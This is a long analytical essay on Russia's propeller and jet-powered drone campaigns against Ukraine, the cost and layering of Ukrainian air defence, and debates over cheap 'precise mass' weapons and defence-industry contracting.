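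Decoys also explain why two Ukrainian totals for October 2026 disagree. The armed forces reported destroying 4,859 Shaheds of all kinds. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 in the matching categories, about 2,300 more, but its count includes the Gerbera and the Parodiya, which are mostly decoys. If Ukraine stopped every decoy, counting them would raise October's interception rate from 75% to 82%, the same as November's. The apparent improvement between the two months could therefore be due to a difference in whether decoys were counted.

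Anokhin counts every launched drone that was not intercepted as a "hit", so the count probably includes drones that landed in fields. In April 2026, 722 drones got past the defence but Russian drones hit only 595 targets, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

Monthly averages also don't show how much attacks differ. Anokhin found that in some very large raids only about 5% of all drones got through, while raids of 100 to 200 drones sometimes achieved 40% to 50%. If saturation explained the difference, the larger raids would have had the higher rates. Geography probably explains it, because large raids often go deep into Ukraine, past many defenders, while small ones often hit towns near the border or the front after a short flight.

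Ukraine has an obvious interest in reporting success, but it also publishes some very poor results. Individual statements deserve more caution. On 6 December 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces stop 95% to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The official rate for October was 89%, so he was probably describing good nights.

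### How the layers work

The defence starts with detection. Ukraine has tens of thousands of acoustic sensors, which pick up the noise of a Shahed's piston engine and track its direction. Radars find drones that fly too high to hear, and optical and infrared cameras help confirm detections. A shared digital map called DELTA combines these reports so commanders can see where a drone is heading and choose what to use against it.

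Jamming suits defence against large raids because it can affect many drones at once without using up ammunition. Gun crews on trucks are the next cheapest option, but they can reach only low-flying drones near their own position. Russia responded by flying Shaheds higher, where Ukraine at first had to use expensive missiles against them. Interceptor drones then gave Ukraine a cheaper way to reach them. According to *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a November 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, interceptor drones can hit Shaheds above 3 km when radar directs them, except in bad weather.

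A crew launches the interceptor towards the drone and steers it by video. In many models, software takes over near the end of the flight and keeps the interceptor on its target. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains that this raises the success rate and lets less skilled operators intercept drones.

RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* points out that interceptors work less well near the ground, where buildings and trees clutter the picture and the supporting radar can lose contact. But a drone that flies low to avoid them comes back within range of the gun crews. Helicopters, light aircraft and fighters can cover places that have no ground crew. Ukraine tries to keep its surface-to-air missiles for cruise and ballistic missiles.

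No single layer of air defense makes most of the interceptions in every region. In one raid of about 800 drones and decoys in September 2025, interceptor drones shot down 150. By February 2026 they accounted for about a third of interceptions across Ukraine. In the Kyiv region the share was 70%, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

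The best-known interceptor is the Sting, made by the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets. Just Security puts its price at about $2,500, and DroneXL (2026) gives $2,100. By early 2026, Ukrainian firms could build up to 1,000 interceptors of all models a day. In March a two-person crew shot down 23 Shaheds with Stings in one engagement. DroneXL reports that crews using the Sting and similar drones claimed over 300 kills in 36 hours in May.

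Those nights were exceptional. Many interceptors miss, and many crews wait all night in places that no drone passes. A fairer cost per kill is the interceptor's price divided by its success rate, plus the crew's nightly cost divided by the number of drones the crew shoots down per night. The table uses the $2,500 price. The success rates are illustrative, and so is the crew cost of $1,000 a night, which covers pay, transport and a share of a radar.

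| Success rate | Drones shot down per crew | Cost per kill | Ratio to a $70,000 Shahed | Ratio to a $2,500 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Two a night | $5,500 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 25% | One every two nights | $12,000 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 10% | One every ten nights | $35,000 | 0.5 | 14 |

Even in the worst case, stopping a Russian-built Shahed costs Ukraine half of what the drone cost Russia. Production figures suggest a similar upper limit. If interceptor drones made a third of Ukraine's kills in May 2026, as they had in February, they destroyed about 2,300 drones. Factories could have built 31,000 interceptors that month at full capacity. If Ukraine had used all of them on those kills, each kill would have cost about $34,000 at the Sting's price. The real cost was almost certainly lower, because the factories may not have reached full capacity and Ukraine also uses interceptors against reconnaissance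 drones.

Decoys are a harder problem because each costs about as much as the interceptor that destroys it. Ukraine can still afford the exchange, but its crews may be busy with decoys while a Shahed flies past. Sensors that better distinguish decoys from Shaheds would then help more than cheaper interceptors.

### Jets that outrun the interceptors

In *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced* (2026), Fabian Hoffmann, who writes the newsletter Missile Matters, argues that Russia's new low-cost, jet-powered cruise missiles are too fast for most interceptor drones and too numerous for the stock of surface-to-air missiles. Ukraine had previously countered Russia's expensive missiles with Western surface-to-air missiles and its cheap propeller drones with interceptor drones. Hoffmann counts six types of the new missile, and by September 2026 they made up half or more of the weapons in some raids.

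The Geran-3 doubled the Shahed's speed to about 350 km/h and raised its cruising height from 4,000 to 7,000 metres, according to *NATO Must Prepare for Russian Missile Swarms* (Hoffmann, 2026). The Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the air-launched Banderol then increased speed to 600 km/h or more, and they cruise far above the reach of simple interceptors.

Faster drones give gun crews less time to fire, and they weaken other layers of air defence too. An interceptor may not reach the right height in time, and if it is slower than its target it cannot catch up from behind. Sound also becomes less useful for locating the drone, because it takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km. In that time a Shahed moves 750 metres and a 600 km/h jet-powered drone moves 2.5 km.

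*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July.

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | About 1,230 |
| October | About 3,900 | 66% | About 1,330 |
| November, nights only | 2,809 | 73% | 747 |
| One week in late November | About 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

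Fenbert reports the September figures, which President Zelensky announced. October's launches are calculated from the official total and the separate rates for jets and propeller drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the late November figures. The 77% covers only jets that Ukraine shot down, so it may leave out some that jamming stopped. About 70 other drones got through that week, so jets made up nearly four fifths of all the drones that got through.

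In late September, President Vladimir Putin said that Ukraine had no "antidote" to the new drones. Ukraine was already stopping more than half of them, and on 6 December Drapatyi put the share at 80% or more. But the number getting through has fallen much less than the percentage getting through, because Russia kept launching more. Late November's 255 a week equals about 1,100 a month, not far below September's total. Drapatyi called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

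Ukraine might have been better prepared. According to RUSI, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms warned in early 2025 that Russia was about to move to jet-powered drones, while most of the effort was still going into intercepting propeller drones. Harasym and colleagues also blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

### The price of stopping a jet

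Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, argues that the alarm over the speed of jet-powered drones is misplaced. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, he says that to conventional air defence such a drone is "simply another aerial target", much like a cruise missile. Ukraine's results support him on the technical point, but Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia produces about 3,000 of these drones a month. By comparison, Russia fired 253 cruise missiles in July, its highest monthly total since November 2024. Air defences that can handle hundreds of targets a month may be far too few, or too expensive, to handle thousands.

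Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40% of the jets and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles. Ukraine stopped 2,062 jets on November nights, and 40% of that is about 825. If each had taken one AIM-9X at the US budget price of $447,000, the missiles alone would have cost about $370 million for the month. Guns and guided rockets would be much cheaper, but there is no public figure for how often pilots use them.

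Hoffmann estimates that the jets cost Russia $150,000 to $250,000 each, compared with $50,000 for a propeller drone, and considers the higher price "entirely justified" by the better chance of getting through. The October rates do not quite support that. A $200,000 jet with a 34% chance of getting through costs about $590,000 per arrival, compared with about $455,000 for a $50,000 propeller drone with an 11% chance. At Drapatyi's 80% interception rate, the jet's cost per arrival rises to $1 million.

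The jet-powered drones help Russia more than Shaheds do because they cost Ukraine more to shoot down. An AIM-9X missile costs about 2.2 times as much as a $200,000 jet drone, whereas a Sting crew usually spends well under half the price of a Shahed to stop one. Some jet drones, such as the Geran-5, also carry heavier warheads. Russia still has reason to launch both types, since Shaheds occupy crews and sensors that Ukraine also needs against the jet drones.

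An interceptor with its own jet engine would be a cheaper option. Ukrainian units have already shot down some of the new weapons with converted Bars missiles, which are small, jet-powered and designed by Ukraine to strike ground targets. Hoffmann warns that such interceptors now compete with Europe's own low-cost cruise missiles for scarce small engines. Welsch says that reliance on Chinese engines slows Russia's output too.

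### American attempts to buy cheaper interceptors

The United States is mainly trying to make missiles cheaper. According to *Pentagon awards contract in race to field cheaper interceptors, missiles* (Livingstone, 2026), the Pentagon awarded almost $11 million in 2026 to X-Bow Systems, a rocket company in New Mexico. The award is part of a programme to develop a weapon against ballistic missiles that costs less than $750,000 a shot, about a fifth of the price of a Patriot. X-Bow prints its own rocket motors, which could also reduce dependence on the two established American manufacturers. The award pays for motor development and a first flight test, so the weapon is still far from production.

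The Air Force wants a separate missile for aircraft and similar targets that costs under $500,000 and is built by the thousand each year. At $500,000, it would cost 2.5 times as much as a $200,000 jet and 14 times as much as a $35,000 drone. It would be cheaper than the $1 million AIM-120, but a poor substitute for a Sting. X-Bow also makes the Buckler, a supersonic interceptor for drones roughly in the Shahed's class. Just Security reports that Ukraine has agreed to supply the Gulf states with its complete air-defence package, including interceptors and electronic warfare.

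Ukraine has the greatest need for the anti-ballistic weapon. From September to November 2026, Ukraine stopped only 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8% of those Russia fired, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Interceptor drones are far too slow to stop such missiles. They can save Patriots by shooting down drones instead, but Welsch attributes only 28% of the destructive power that reached Ukraine in July to drones, and most of it to missiles. A country can therefore nearly solve the problem of cheap propeller drones and still suffer severe damage.

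### Does growing investment eventually favour defence?

AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offer a more general reason to expect defenders to catch up. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), they use simple models to suggest that when an attacker and a defender both invest more in the same kind of conflict, the growing investment may help the attacker at first and the defender later.

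One of their models describes a ground invasion. When both armies are small, the defender cannot guard the whole border, so extra troops on both sides mostly help the attacker, who can send them through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the border, further growth on both sides helps the defender. Their other model describes the search for software flaws. If both sides search a little, the attacker will probably find some flaws that the defender has missed. If both search exhaustively, the defender finds and repairs nearly everything the attacker could use.

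Air defence can work in the same way. Suppose each interceptor crew along a drone's route has a 20% chance of stopping it, and both sides expand at the same pace.

| Drones launched | Crews along each route | Share getting through | Number getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80% | 80 |
| 500 | 5 | 33% | 164 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11% | 107 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 23 |

The number of drones getting through doubles and then falls, although neither side has improved its weapons. This happens only if every crew can engage every drone that passes. If each crew can engage only a few, twice as many crews stop only twice as many drones, and the number getting through doubles too. In the earlier saturation model, for example, doubling both the 100 attackers and the 80 that the defence can engage raises the number getting through from 28 to 56. Growth on both sides therefore helps a defender whose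 main problem is gaps in coverage rather than too few shots.

Ukraine's record fits the later stage of the argument better than the early one. Launches rose by about 40% between October 2025 and May 2026, while the number of drones that got through fell by about 35%. In February 2026 the interception rate ranged from 72% to 94%, depending on the type of attack and the region. The large differences between regions suggest that coverage also mattered.

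Russia's gains in 2025 seem to have come mainly from changes to its weapons and how it used them, rather than from launching more. In the winter of 2024–25, launches multiplied without weakening the defence much. From March to October 2025, monthly launches rose by only 26%, but the number getting through rose by more than 160%. Anokhin attributes the improvement to shorter flights, better antennas, and cameras and modems that let operators change course. Jensen and Atalan emphasise new tactics, such as overlapping routes, staggered waves and higher flight.

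Ukraine's recovery has the same complication, because the interceptor drone was also a new weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models hold the weapons fixed and vary only the amount invested, whereas both sides in this war changed their weapons every few months. No one has published what each side spent, so we cannot check whether their investments grew at the same rate. The evidence is compatible with the argument but cannot confirm it.

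The jets probably restarted the process from a low level of investment. When they arrived in numbers, Ukraine had thousands of interceptors but few that could catch them. Since September, Ukraine's interception rate has risen while Russian launches have grown, and the number getting through seems to have levelled off. This may be the start of the turn towards defence, but three months of data is too little to be confident.

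How soon Ukraine could complete that turn depends on whether it can build fast interceptors as quickly as it built slow ones. The first recorded interceptor kill came in May 2025, about seven months after the Sting was first tested, and interceptor drones took another nine months to reach a third of all kills. If jet-powered interceptors take the same 16 months from their first tests, they will not reach a comparable share until well into 2027, and the shortage of engines could delay them further.

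## Whether cheap precision weapons can replace expensive ones

Ukraine stops most of the cheap weapons that Russia launches, yet Russia keeps building more, and the United States has started to build its own. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks such weapons will be a regular feature of war. His case for what he calls precise mass has four premises:

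- Accuracy has become cheap.
- Factories can build cheap weapons quickly.
- Large numbers can make up for the weakness of each weapon.
- Both weak and strong states can therefore gain.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz concedes that many cheap one-way attack drones cannot match the more expensive Tomahawk, and he avoids the word "revolutionary". He expects the largest gains to go to armed forces that reorganise themselves around the new weapons. Before defeating France in 1870–71, Prussia reorganised its forces around railways, rifles and telegraphs that others had invented.

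### Where the idea came from

In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of their targets. By 1991 the United States could hit individual buildings, but few countries managed to copy this ability. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, give three reasons. A state needed satellites or reconnaissance aircraft to find targets and aircraft or ships to launch the weapons, most of this equipment was very expensive, and making it all work together took highly trained people. Commercial satellites, better manufacturing and widely available guidance technology have since lowered these barriers.

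The argument for buying many cheap weapons is older than the Shahed. In the 1990s, Libicki predicted in *The Small and the Many* that "the large, the complex, and the few" would have to give way. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, developed the idea over the following decades. In *The Future of Warfare*, Hammes (2014) described a hobbyist's balsa and plywood aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic in 2003, steered by GPS and burning less than a gallon of fuel. He argued that a swarm of such aircraft might overwhelm advanced defences even if only half of them worked. He still wanted some expensive weapons, and suggested buying 600 or 700 F-35 fighters instead of more than 2,400.

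His cost forecast was much too optimistic. He expected 3D printing to cut the price of a Tomahawk to $470,000, so that the $2 billion price of one bomber would buy about 4,000 of them. The Navy's 2027 request puts the price at $3.8 million each, so $2 billion would buy about 530. Long-range strike did become cheap, but through simpler weapons with ordinary engines and commercial electronics.

Hammes often compares today's expensive weapons to battleships, which aircraft made nearly obsolete in the Second World War. Hammes (2016), in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, adds that this took almost 20 years, so navies were right to build battleships at first but failed to notice when aircraft surpassed battleships. The comparison also supports keeping some expensive equipment, because the aircraft that sank battleships at sea often flew from carriers, which were among the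 most expensive ships a navy could build.

*Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (Hammes, 2020) describes new weapons as first assisting old ones, then becoming their partners and finally replacing them. Russia's drones have reached the partner stage, since Russia uses them alongside missiles and still buys both.

### How quickly numbers can grow

Horowitz and Kahn wrote in March 2026 that the United States could expand production of LUCAS within months, citing Russia's rapid growth. Russia's record partly supports this. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* counts about 250 Shahed launches in October 2022 and 5,000 to 6,000 a month in the second half of 2025. That increase took almost three years, and much of it came after the autumn of 2024. A state can therefore expand production very quickly once it has factories and suppliers, but setting them up may take a year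 or two.

### Finding targets and protecting launchers

Cheap guidance takes a weapon to a set of coordinates, but somebody still has to find the target. Public maps and commercial satellite pictures are usually enough to locate a refinery or a power station. A mobile missile launcher is much harder to target because it may have left by the time a slow drone arrives.

Cheap weapons can sometimes hit moving targets. In *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*, Hammes (2025) cites Pentagon figures for attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement between October 2023 and March 2025. The Houthis targeted merchant ships 145 times, sinking two and killing four sailors. They targeted American warships more than 170 times without hitting one. These figures include attacks with missiles and explosive boats as well as drones. Merchant ships are easier to hit because they are slow and unprotected, and they normally broadcast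 their positions. The Houthis' failure to hit warships suggests that defences were a bigger obstacle than movement.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) objects to calling long-range drones "cheap cruise missiles" because an operator with live video can redirect some of them in flight. Few cruise missiles can be redirected this way, which helps against moving targets. However, redirecting a drone depends on communications links that Ukraine has learned to block. In February 2026, for example, it stopped Russia from using Starlink freely.

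An enemy can also destroy the launchers, as Israel and the United States did to much of Iran's missile force. Expensive weapons are often more vulnerable to this. A JASSM, for example, needs an aircraft that depends on an airfield. Hammes cites a Stimson Center study which found that Chinese missiles could close American and Japanese air bases for up to a month at the start of a war. Cheaper weapons can be launched from a truck or a shipping container, which is much harder to find than a runway.

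Range is a bigger problem for the cheap weapons. LUCAS can fly about 800 km and the Barracuda-500 a little over 900 km. Russia can reach most of Ukraine from its own territory, but the United States would have to launch them from ships, aircraft or an ally's land within range of China. A low-cost missile that needs a bomber still depends heavily on expensive equipment.

### Whether numbers make up for weakness

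*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, uses Lanchester's laws and Hughes's salvo equations to explain why numbers matter. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so a force with six times as many units could match an enemy whose units were 36 times as good. The law applies when every unit on each side can keep shooting at any unit on the other, because each early loss then also reduces the return fire.

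A strike missile flies once and does not shoot back at the interceptors, so the square law greatly exaggerates the value of buying more missiles. The salvo equations, which Wayne Hughes developed for naval battles, fit better. In these equations, the number of ships disabled is the number of missiles arriving minus the number the defenders can stop, divided by the number of hits needed to disable one ship. Extra missiles are therefore worth most just above the number the defenders can stop. For example, if a ship can stop 20 missiles and two hits disable it, a salvo of 20 achieves nothing, but a salvo of 22 disables the ship.

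The number of hits needed to disable a ship depends on the warhead. Hammes cites a US Naval Postgraduate School study in which an average of 1.2 cruise-missile hits put a ship out of action. Those attacks took place between 1967 and 1994, and many of the missiles carried warheads several times as heavy as a Shahed's. Small drones would probably need more hits, unless one struck something that burned or exploded.

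Hammes proposes making up for small warheads by choosing targets that already contain fuel or ammunition. He cites accidental fires that put three American aircraft carriers out of action for between seven weeks and nine months. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and destroyed several long-range bombers on the ground. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, credits the attack's success more to ingenuity and daring than to the drones. Concrete shelters would have protected the bombers from such small charges.

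A relatively cheap weapon can also carry a large warhead. The Hoover Institution notes that Ukraine uses one such weapon, the Flamingo, against fortified targets deep inside Russia. But the Flamingo costs about half as much as a Tomahawk, so it is weak evidence of what a $200,000 missile can do.

CSIS counts around 55,000 drones and just under 2,000 missiles launched by Russia in 2025, and says a drone carries as little as a tenth of a missile's payload. At that ratio, if 40% of the drones were decoys, the other 33,000 carried the same payload as 3,300 missiles. If 15% of those drones and half of the missiles got through, about 1,000 missiles arrived, and the drones delivered the payload of about 500 more. On these illustrative rates, the drones added substantially to what the missiles delivered but would not have replaced them.

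### The case that drones had not revolutionised war

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests the popular claims that drones evade air defences and so favour the attacker, that they let poor states match rich ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. It rejects all three after examining the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and so need skilled crews and support from other expensive equipment.

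Their study covered reusable drones weighing more than 600 kg, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2. A commander who loses nine in ten of these will soon have none left. The finding that drones are vulnerable also holds for the Shahed, but vulnerability matters much less for a disposable weapon. Russia never expected any Shaheds to return, so it can keep attacking even if it loses nine in ten.

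Later wars support their view that drones would not favour the attacker on land. CSIS notes that Ukraine's front line has moved little since the first year of fighting. CNAS (2024) found drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other. Hammes himself now thinks cheap drones and constant surveillance favour the defender on the battlefield, because attacking troops have to move, which exposes them.

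Close combat has changed more than the 2022 study suggested, mainly because of short-range drones rather than long-range weapons. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) reports Ukrainian estimates that drones cause more than 70% of battlefield losses. Short-range drones account for most of that share, but both armies still need soldiers to take and hold ground.

The claim about poor states now looks partly right. Ukraine can attack refineries and air bases deep inside Russia, and by March 2025 the United States had spent about $1 billion protecting ships from the Houthis. Neither Ukraine nor the Houthis could have afforded a fleet of bombers. But cheap weapons have not removed the advantage of wealth, because Russia has used its much larger economy to launch drones in huge numbers.

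Horowitz's claim that both weak and strong states can gain is true of their ability to strike, but less clearly true of their relative power. Horowitz and Schwartz compared countries in eight technologies, including bombers, submarines and satellites, and found that the large American lead had probably discouraged some rivals from competing directly. If those rivals can now buy accurate weapons cheaply, the United States loses part of that advantage, even though it can also fire more weapons itself.

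### Destroying targets and winning wars

A state can destroy many targets without getting what it went to war for. Coercion is the use of force to change an opponent's decisions, and scholars distinguish two main types. Punishment makes resisting more painful, for example by cutting off a city's electricity. Denial weakens the opponent's ability to fight, so that resisting seems pointless. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that punishment rarely works, while denial sometimes does.

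Russia's campaign fits Pape's conclusion so far, because the strikes have neither broken Ukraine's political cohesion nor forced a settlement. CSIS argues that they still impose a cumulative burden, since Ukraine has to keep repairing its grid, buying interceptors and living with constant alerts. CSIS counted 358 regional damage reports in 2023 and 1,553 in 2025. On 13 December 2025, an attack with nearly 500 drones and various missiles left more than a million people without power.

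Some of the campaign looks more like denial. In a typical month, a region near the front recorded damage on two days in 2023 and on 12 days in 2025. The figure for regions far from the front rose only from two to three. These counts include days with any damage, so they do not measure its severity. Still, the pattern suggests that Russia was hitting the roads, depots and power supplies that support Ukraine's army. Pape's theory implies that such attacks will produce concessions only if they help Russia win on the ground, where its gains have been small.

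The political scientist Amy Zegart, whom Calcara and colleagues quote, argues that cheap drones can make a state's threats more credible. Because drones cost little and risk few of the attacker's soldiers, a state can threaten to "keep shooting forever" and be believed. Russia has made that threat credible, but Ukraine has still not given in, probably because Russia is demanding so much. It wants Ukraine to surrender four regions, accept neutrality and give up joining NATO, which many Ukrainians could reasonably consider worse than more bombing. In 1999, by contrast, Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after 78 days of NATO bombing. NATO wanted far less from Serbia than Russia wants from Ukraine, though the threat of invasion and weak Russian support may also have influenced Serbia.

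Iran's results are harder to judge. Horowitz and Kahn describe its strategy as keeping up pressure until its opponents ran short of air defences. The attacks did not stop the American and Israeli campaign in March, and it is unclear how much the damage to Gulf economies contributed to the April ceasefire. By December, talks had stalled without a settlement. Iran's clearest success was helping to deplete American munitions, which may have been one reason Washington paused in July. Depleting munitions is closer to denial than to punishment, and the cheap drones were only partly responsible for it, because ballistic missiles used up most of the Patriots.

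The Houthis came closer to a political success. Hammes suggests that they could be said to have defeated the United States, because Washington stopped bombing them and they kept attacking. But under the truce that Oman brokered in May 2025, the Houthis also agreed not to attack American ships. That limited concession got them an end to the bombing, which is more than Russia has obtained from Ukraine with far more weapons.

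Hammes thinks long-range strikes may eventually win a war by exhausting the enemy's economy, which he says is how wars between healthy major powers have ended since 1750. His list includes both world wars but omits the wars Prussia won on the battlefield within months, against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Economic exhaustion can end a long war, and cheap weapons may speed it up for either side. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that states may find war easier to start and harder to finish if they expect machines to make it cheap and controllable, and that only large numbers of soldiers can settle a war for national survival.

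### Two states with the same budget

Suppose two states each have $1.3 billion to spend on strike weapons. At the usually quoted prices, one buys 1,000 high-end missiles and the other buys about 6,000 low-cost cruise missiles. Both know where their targets are and have enough launchers. The chances of success below are illustrative.

In a war against dispersed soft targets, each state faces 3,000 radars, fuel tanks and parked aircraft, and one hit from either type of missile disables any of them. If 90% of the high-end missiles arrive, they disable 900 targets. The state with low-cost missiles can send two at each target. If 70% of those arrive, each target has a 91% chance of being hit at least once, so they disable about 2,730. The low-cost missiles disable more targets than the high-end ones as long as more than about 16% of them arrive.

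Now suppose the targets are 50 bunkers, and a high-end missile has an 80% chance of destroying a bunker if it arrives. Firing two at each bunker destroys about 46 and leaves 900 missiles for other targets. If a low-cost missile has only a 1% chance of destroying a bunker when it arrives, firing all 6,000 would destroy about 28.

Against a strong air defence, the outcome depends on how many missiles arrive together. A hypothetical defence could engage 300 missiles a night, stopping 95% of the low-cost missiles it engages but only 40% of the stealthier high-end ones.

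| Case | 1,000 high-end missiles | 6,000 low-cost missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 dispersed soft targets | 900 disabled | About 2,730 disabled |
| 50 bunkers | About 46 destroyed, using 100 missiles | About 28 destroyed, using all 6,000 |
| Strong defence, attack spread over 20 nights | 600 missiles arrive | 300 missiles arrive |
| Strong defence, attack spread over five nights | 600 missiles arrive | 4,575 missiles arrive |

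If the second state launches its 6,000 low-cost missiles over 20 nights, the defence faces 300 a night, the most it can engage. If the state launches them over five nights, the defence faces 1,200 a night and cannot engage 900 of them. Each night's attack would be about 50% larger than Russia's raid of about 800 drones and decoys in September 2025. If the defence could engage all 1,200, only 60 a night would get through.

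Even the slow campaign could succeed if the defender ran out of interceptors. With 4,500 in stock and one fired at each missile, the defence would last 15 nights. All 1,500 low-cost missiles launched over the last five nights would then arrive. The outcome also depends on the price ratio. At the prices in the 2027 American budget request, the same money buys eight low-cost missiles for each high-end one, or 400 a night over 20 nights. That is 100 more than the defence can engage each night, and 2,300 would arrive in total.

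### The case for buying both

A third state could spend a tenth of the same budget on 100 high-end missiles and the rest on 5,400 low-cost ones. It would destroy about 46 of the 50 bunkers and disable about 2,600 of the 3,000 soft targets. Compared with the state that bought only low-cost missiles, it would disable about 130 fewer soft targets but gain the ability to destroy nearly all the bunkers.

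Horowitz and Schwartz recommend a mix for similar reasons. They expect cheap weapons to complement expensive ones rather than serve as a stopgap until factories can build more high-end missiles. Cheap weapons can overwhelm defences or hit undefended targets, while stealthy weapons are more likely to destroy the most important targets. Submarines and stealthy aircraft can also survive an enemy's cheap weapons by staying hidden.

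Low-cost and high-end missiles can be more effective together. In the example, the strong defence would stop 20 of 50 high-end missiles attacking alone. If 600 low-cost missiles arrived with them and the defenders could not tell the two apart, the defenders would engage only about 23 of the high-end missiles and stop nine. But defenders can often tell slow drones from missiles, as Ukraine does when it chooses which interceptor to use, and this reduces the benefit of mixing them. A low-cost jet-powered drone that flies like a cruise missile is harder to distinguish from one.

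Stealth may also become less useful. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the F-35, which is due to serve until 2070, will become detectable decades earlier. If that is right, the expensive part of the mix should include more submarines and long-range missiles with penetrating warheads. The decline of stealth would not make cheap missiles any better at destroying bunkers.

The United States still spends mostly on expensive weapons but is moving towards a mix. The National Defense University (2025) describes a persistent American bias towards buying small numbers of costly weapons, and Horowitz and Kahn put spending on precise mass at less than 0.5% of the defence budget. The 2027 request has about $5 billion for JASSM and Tomahawk, roughly 14 times the $355 million for the Air Force's low-cost missiles. If the Air Force does buy nearly 8,000 low-cost missiles in 2031 at just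 over $500,000 each, it will spend about $4 billion on them that year, which would greatly narrow the gap.

Russia already has a more even mix when measured by spending. In 2025 it launched about 27 drones for every missile. If 40% of the drones were decoys at $2,500 and the rest cost $70,000 each, the drones cost about $2.4 billion in total, compared with about $2 billion for the missiles at an assumed average of $1 million each. Horowitz and Kahn note that Russia has used the drones to exhaust air defences and clear the way for its hypersonic missiles, much as Horowitz and Schwartz recommend. Russia has also added low-cost jet-powered weapons that fall between its propeller drones and high-end missiles, which suggests that its commanders found the drones too easy to stop and the missiles too scarce.

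## What changes for the defence industry

Armed forces that buy both cheap and expensive missiles deal with two kinds of supplier. Lockheed Martin is the only main contractor for JASSM, and Raytheon, part of RTX, is the only one for Tomahawk. Each has built its missile for more than twenty years. The new low-cost cruise missiles come from several companies with competing designs. The Pentagon divides its purchase among them at prices agreed in advance, and expects them to pay for much of their own expansion.

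### Who pays and who takes the risk

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has presented the pricing as a break with the past. "We're not doing this on a cost-plus basis," he told a House subcommittee in May 2026, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon signs deals with industry to rapidly field 10,000 low-cost missiles* (2026). Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays what the company spends and adds a fee, so taxpayers cover any overrun. A fixed-price contract makes the company cover the overrun but lets it keep the savings if it builds the weapon for less.

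Some missile production contracts already have fixed prices. In 2025 the Air Force added $4.3 billion at a firm fixed price to its contract for JASSM and LRASM, JASSM's anti-ship version, according to Overt Defense's *Lockheed Martin Awarded $9.5 Billion Contract for LRASM and JASSM* (2025). Cost-plus contracts are more common during development, when costs are hard to predict. The larger change is that some companies now develop weapons with their own money. Sandboxx reports that Anduril funded the ground-launched version of the Barracuda-500 this way.

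Anduril is also building ahead of its orders. Free Press (2026) puts the cost of its Ohio factory at nearly $1 billion. The plant will make other products too, but if half the cost is assigned to the Barracuda and each missile sold contributes an illustrative $40,000 towards it, Anduril would have to sell 12,500 missiles to recover that $500 million. The 3,000 in its ground-launched agreement would recover $120 million.

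Established firms are also investing their own money. Lockheed Martin says it has spent more than $7 billion on expanding capacity since President Trump's first term, including about $2 billion for munitions, according to Naval News' *LRASM and JASSM Production to Triple Under New US Air Force Contract* (2026). The article also mentions government-owned production equipment on the JASSM and LRASM contracts, so Lockheed does not bear the whole cost. In a separate deal, the engine and electronics maker Honeywell agreed to invest $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Inks Deals to Boost Production of Key Weapons* (2026). The Department of War says only that "several" of the newer suppliers will reach full production without its direct investment.

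The two groups differ most in what happens if orders stop. A multiyear contract usually obliges the government to pay a cancellation charge if it withdraws early, because the company has spent money it expected to recover from later orders. In November 2026 the White House warned Congress that the Army and Navy could owe up to $4.4 billion if Tomahawk production had no funding by June 2027 (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Stopping could therefore cost more than the Navy's whole 2027 request of $3.0 billion for 785 Tomahawks.

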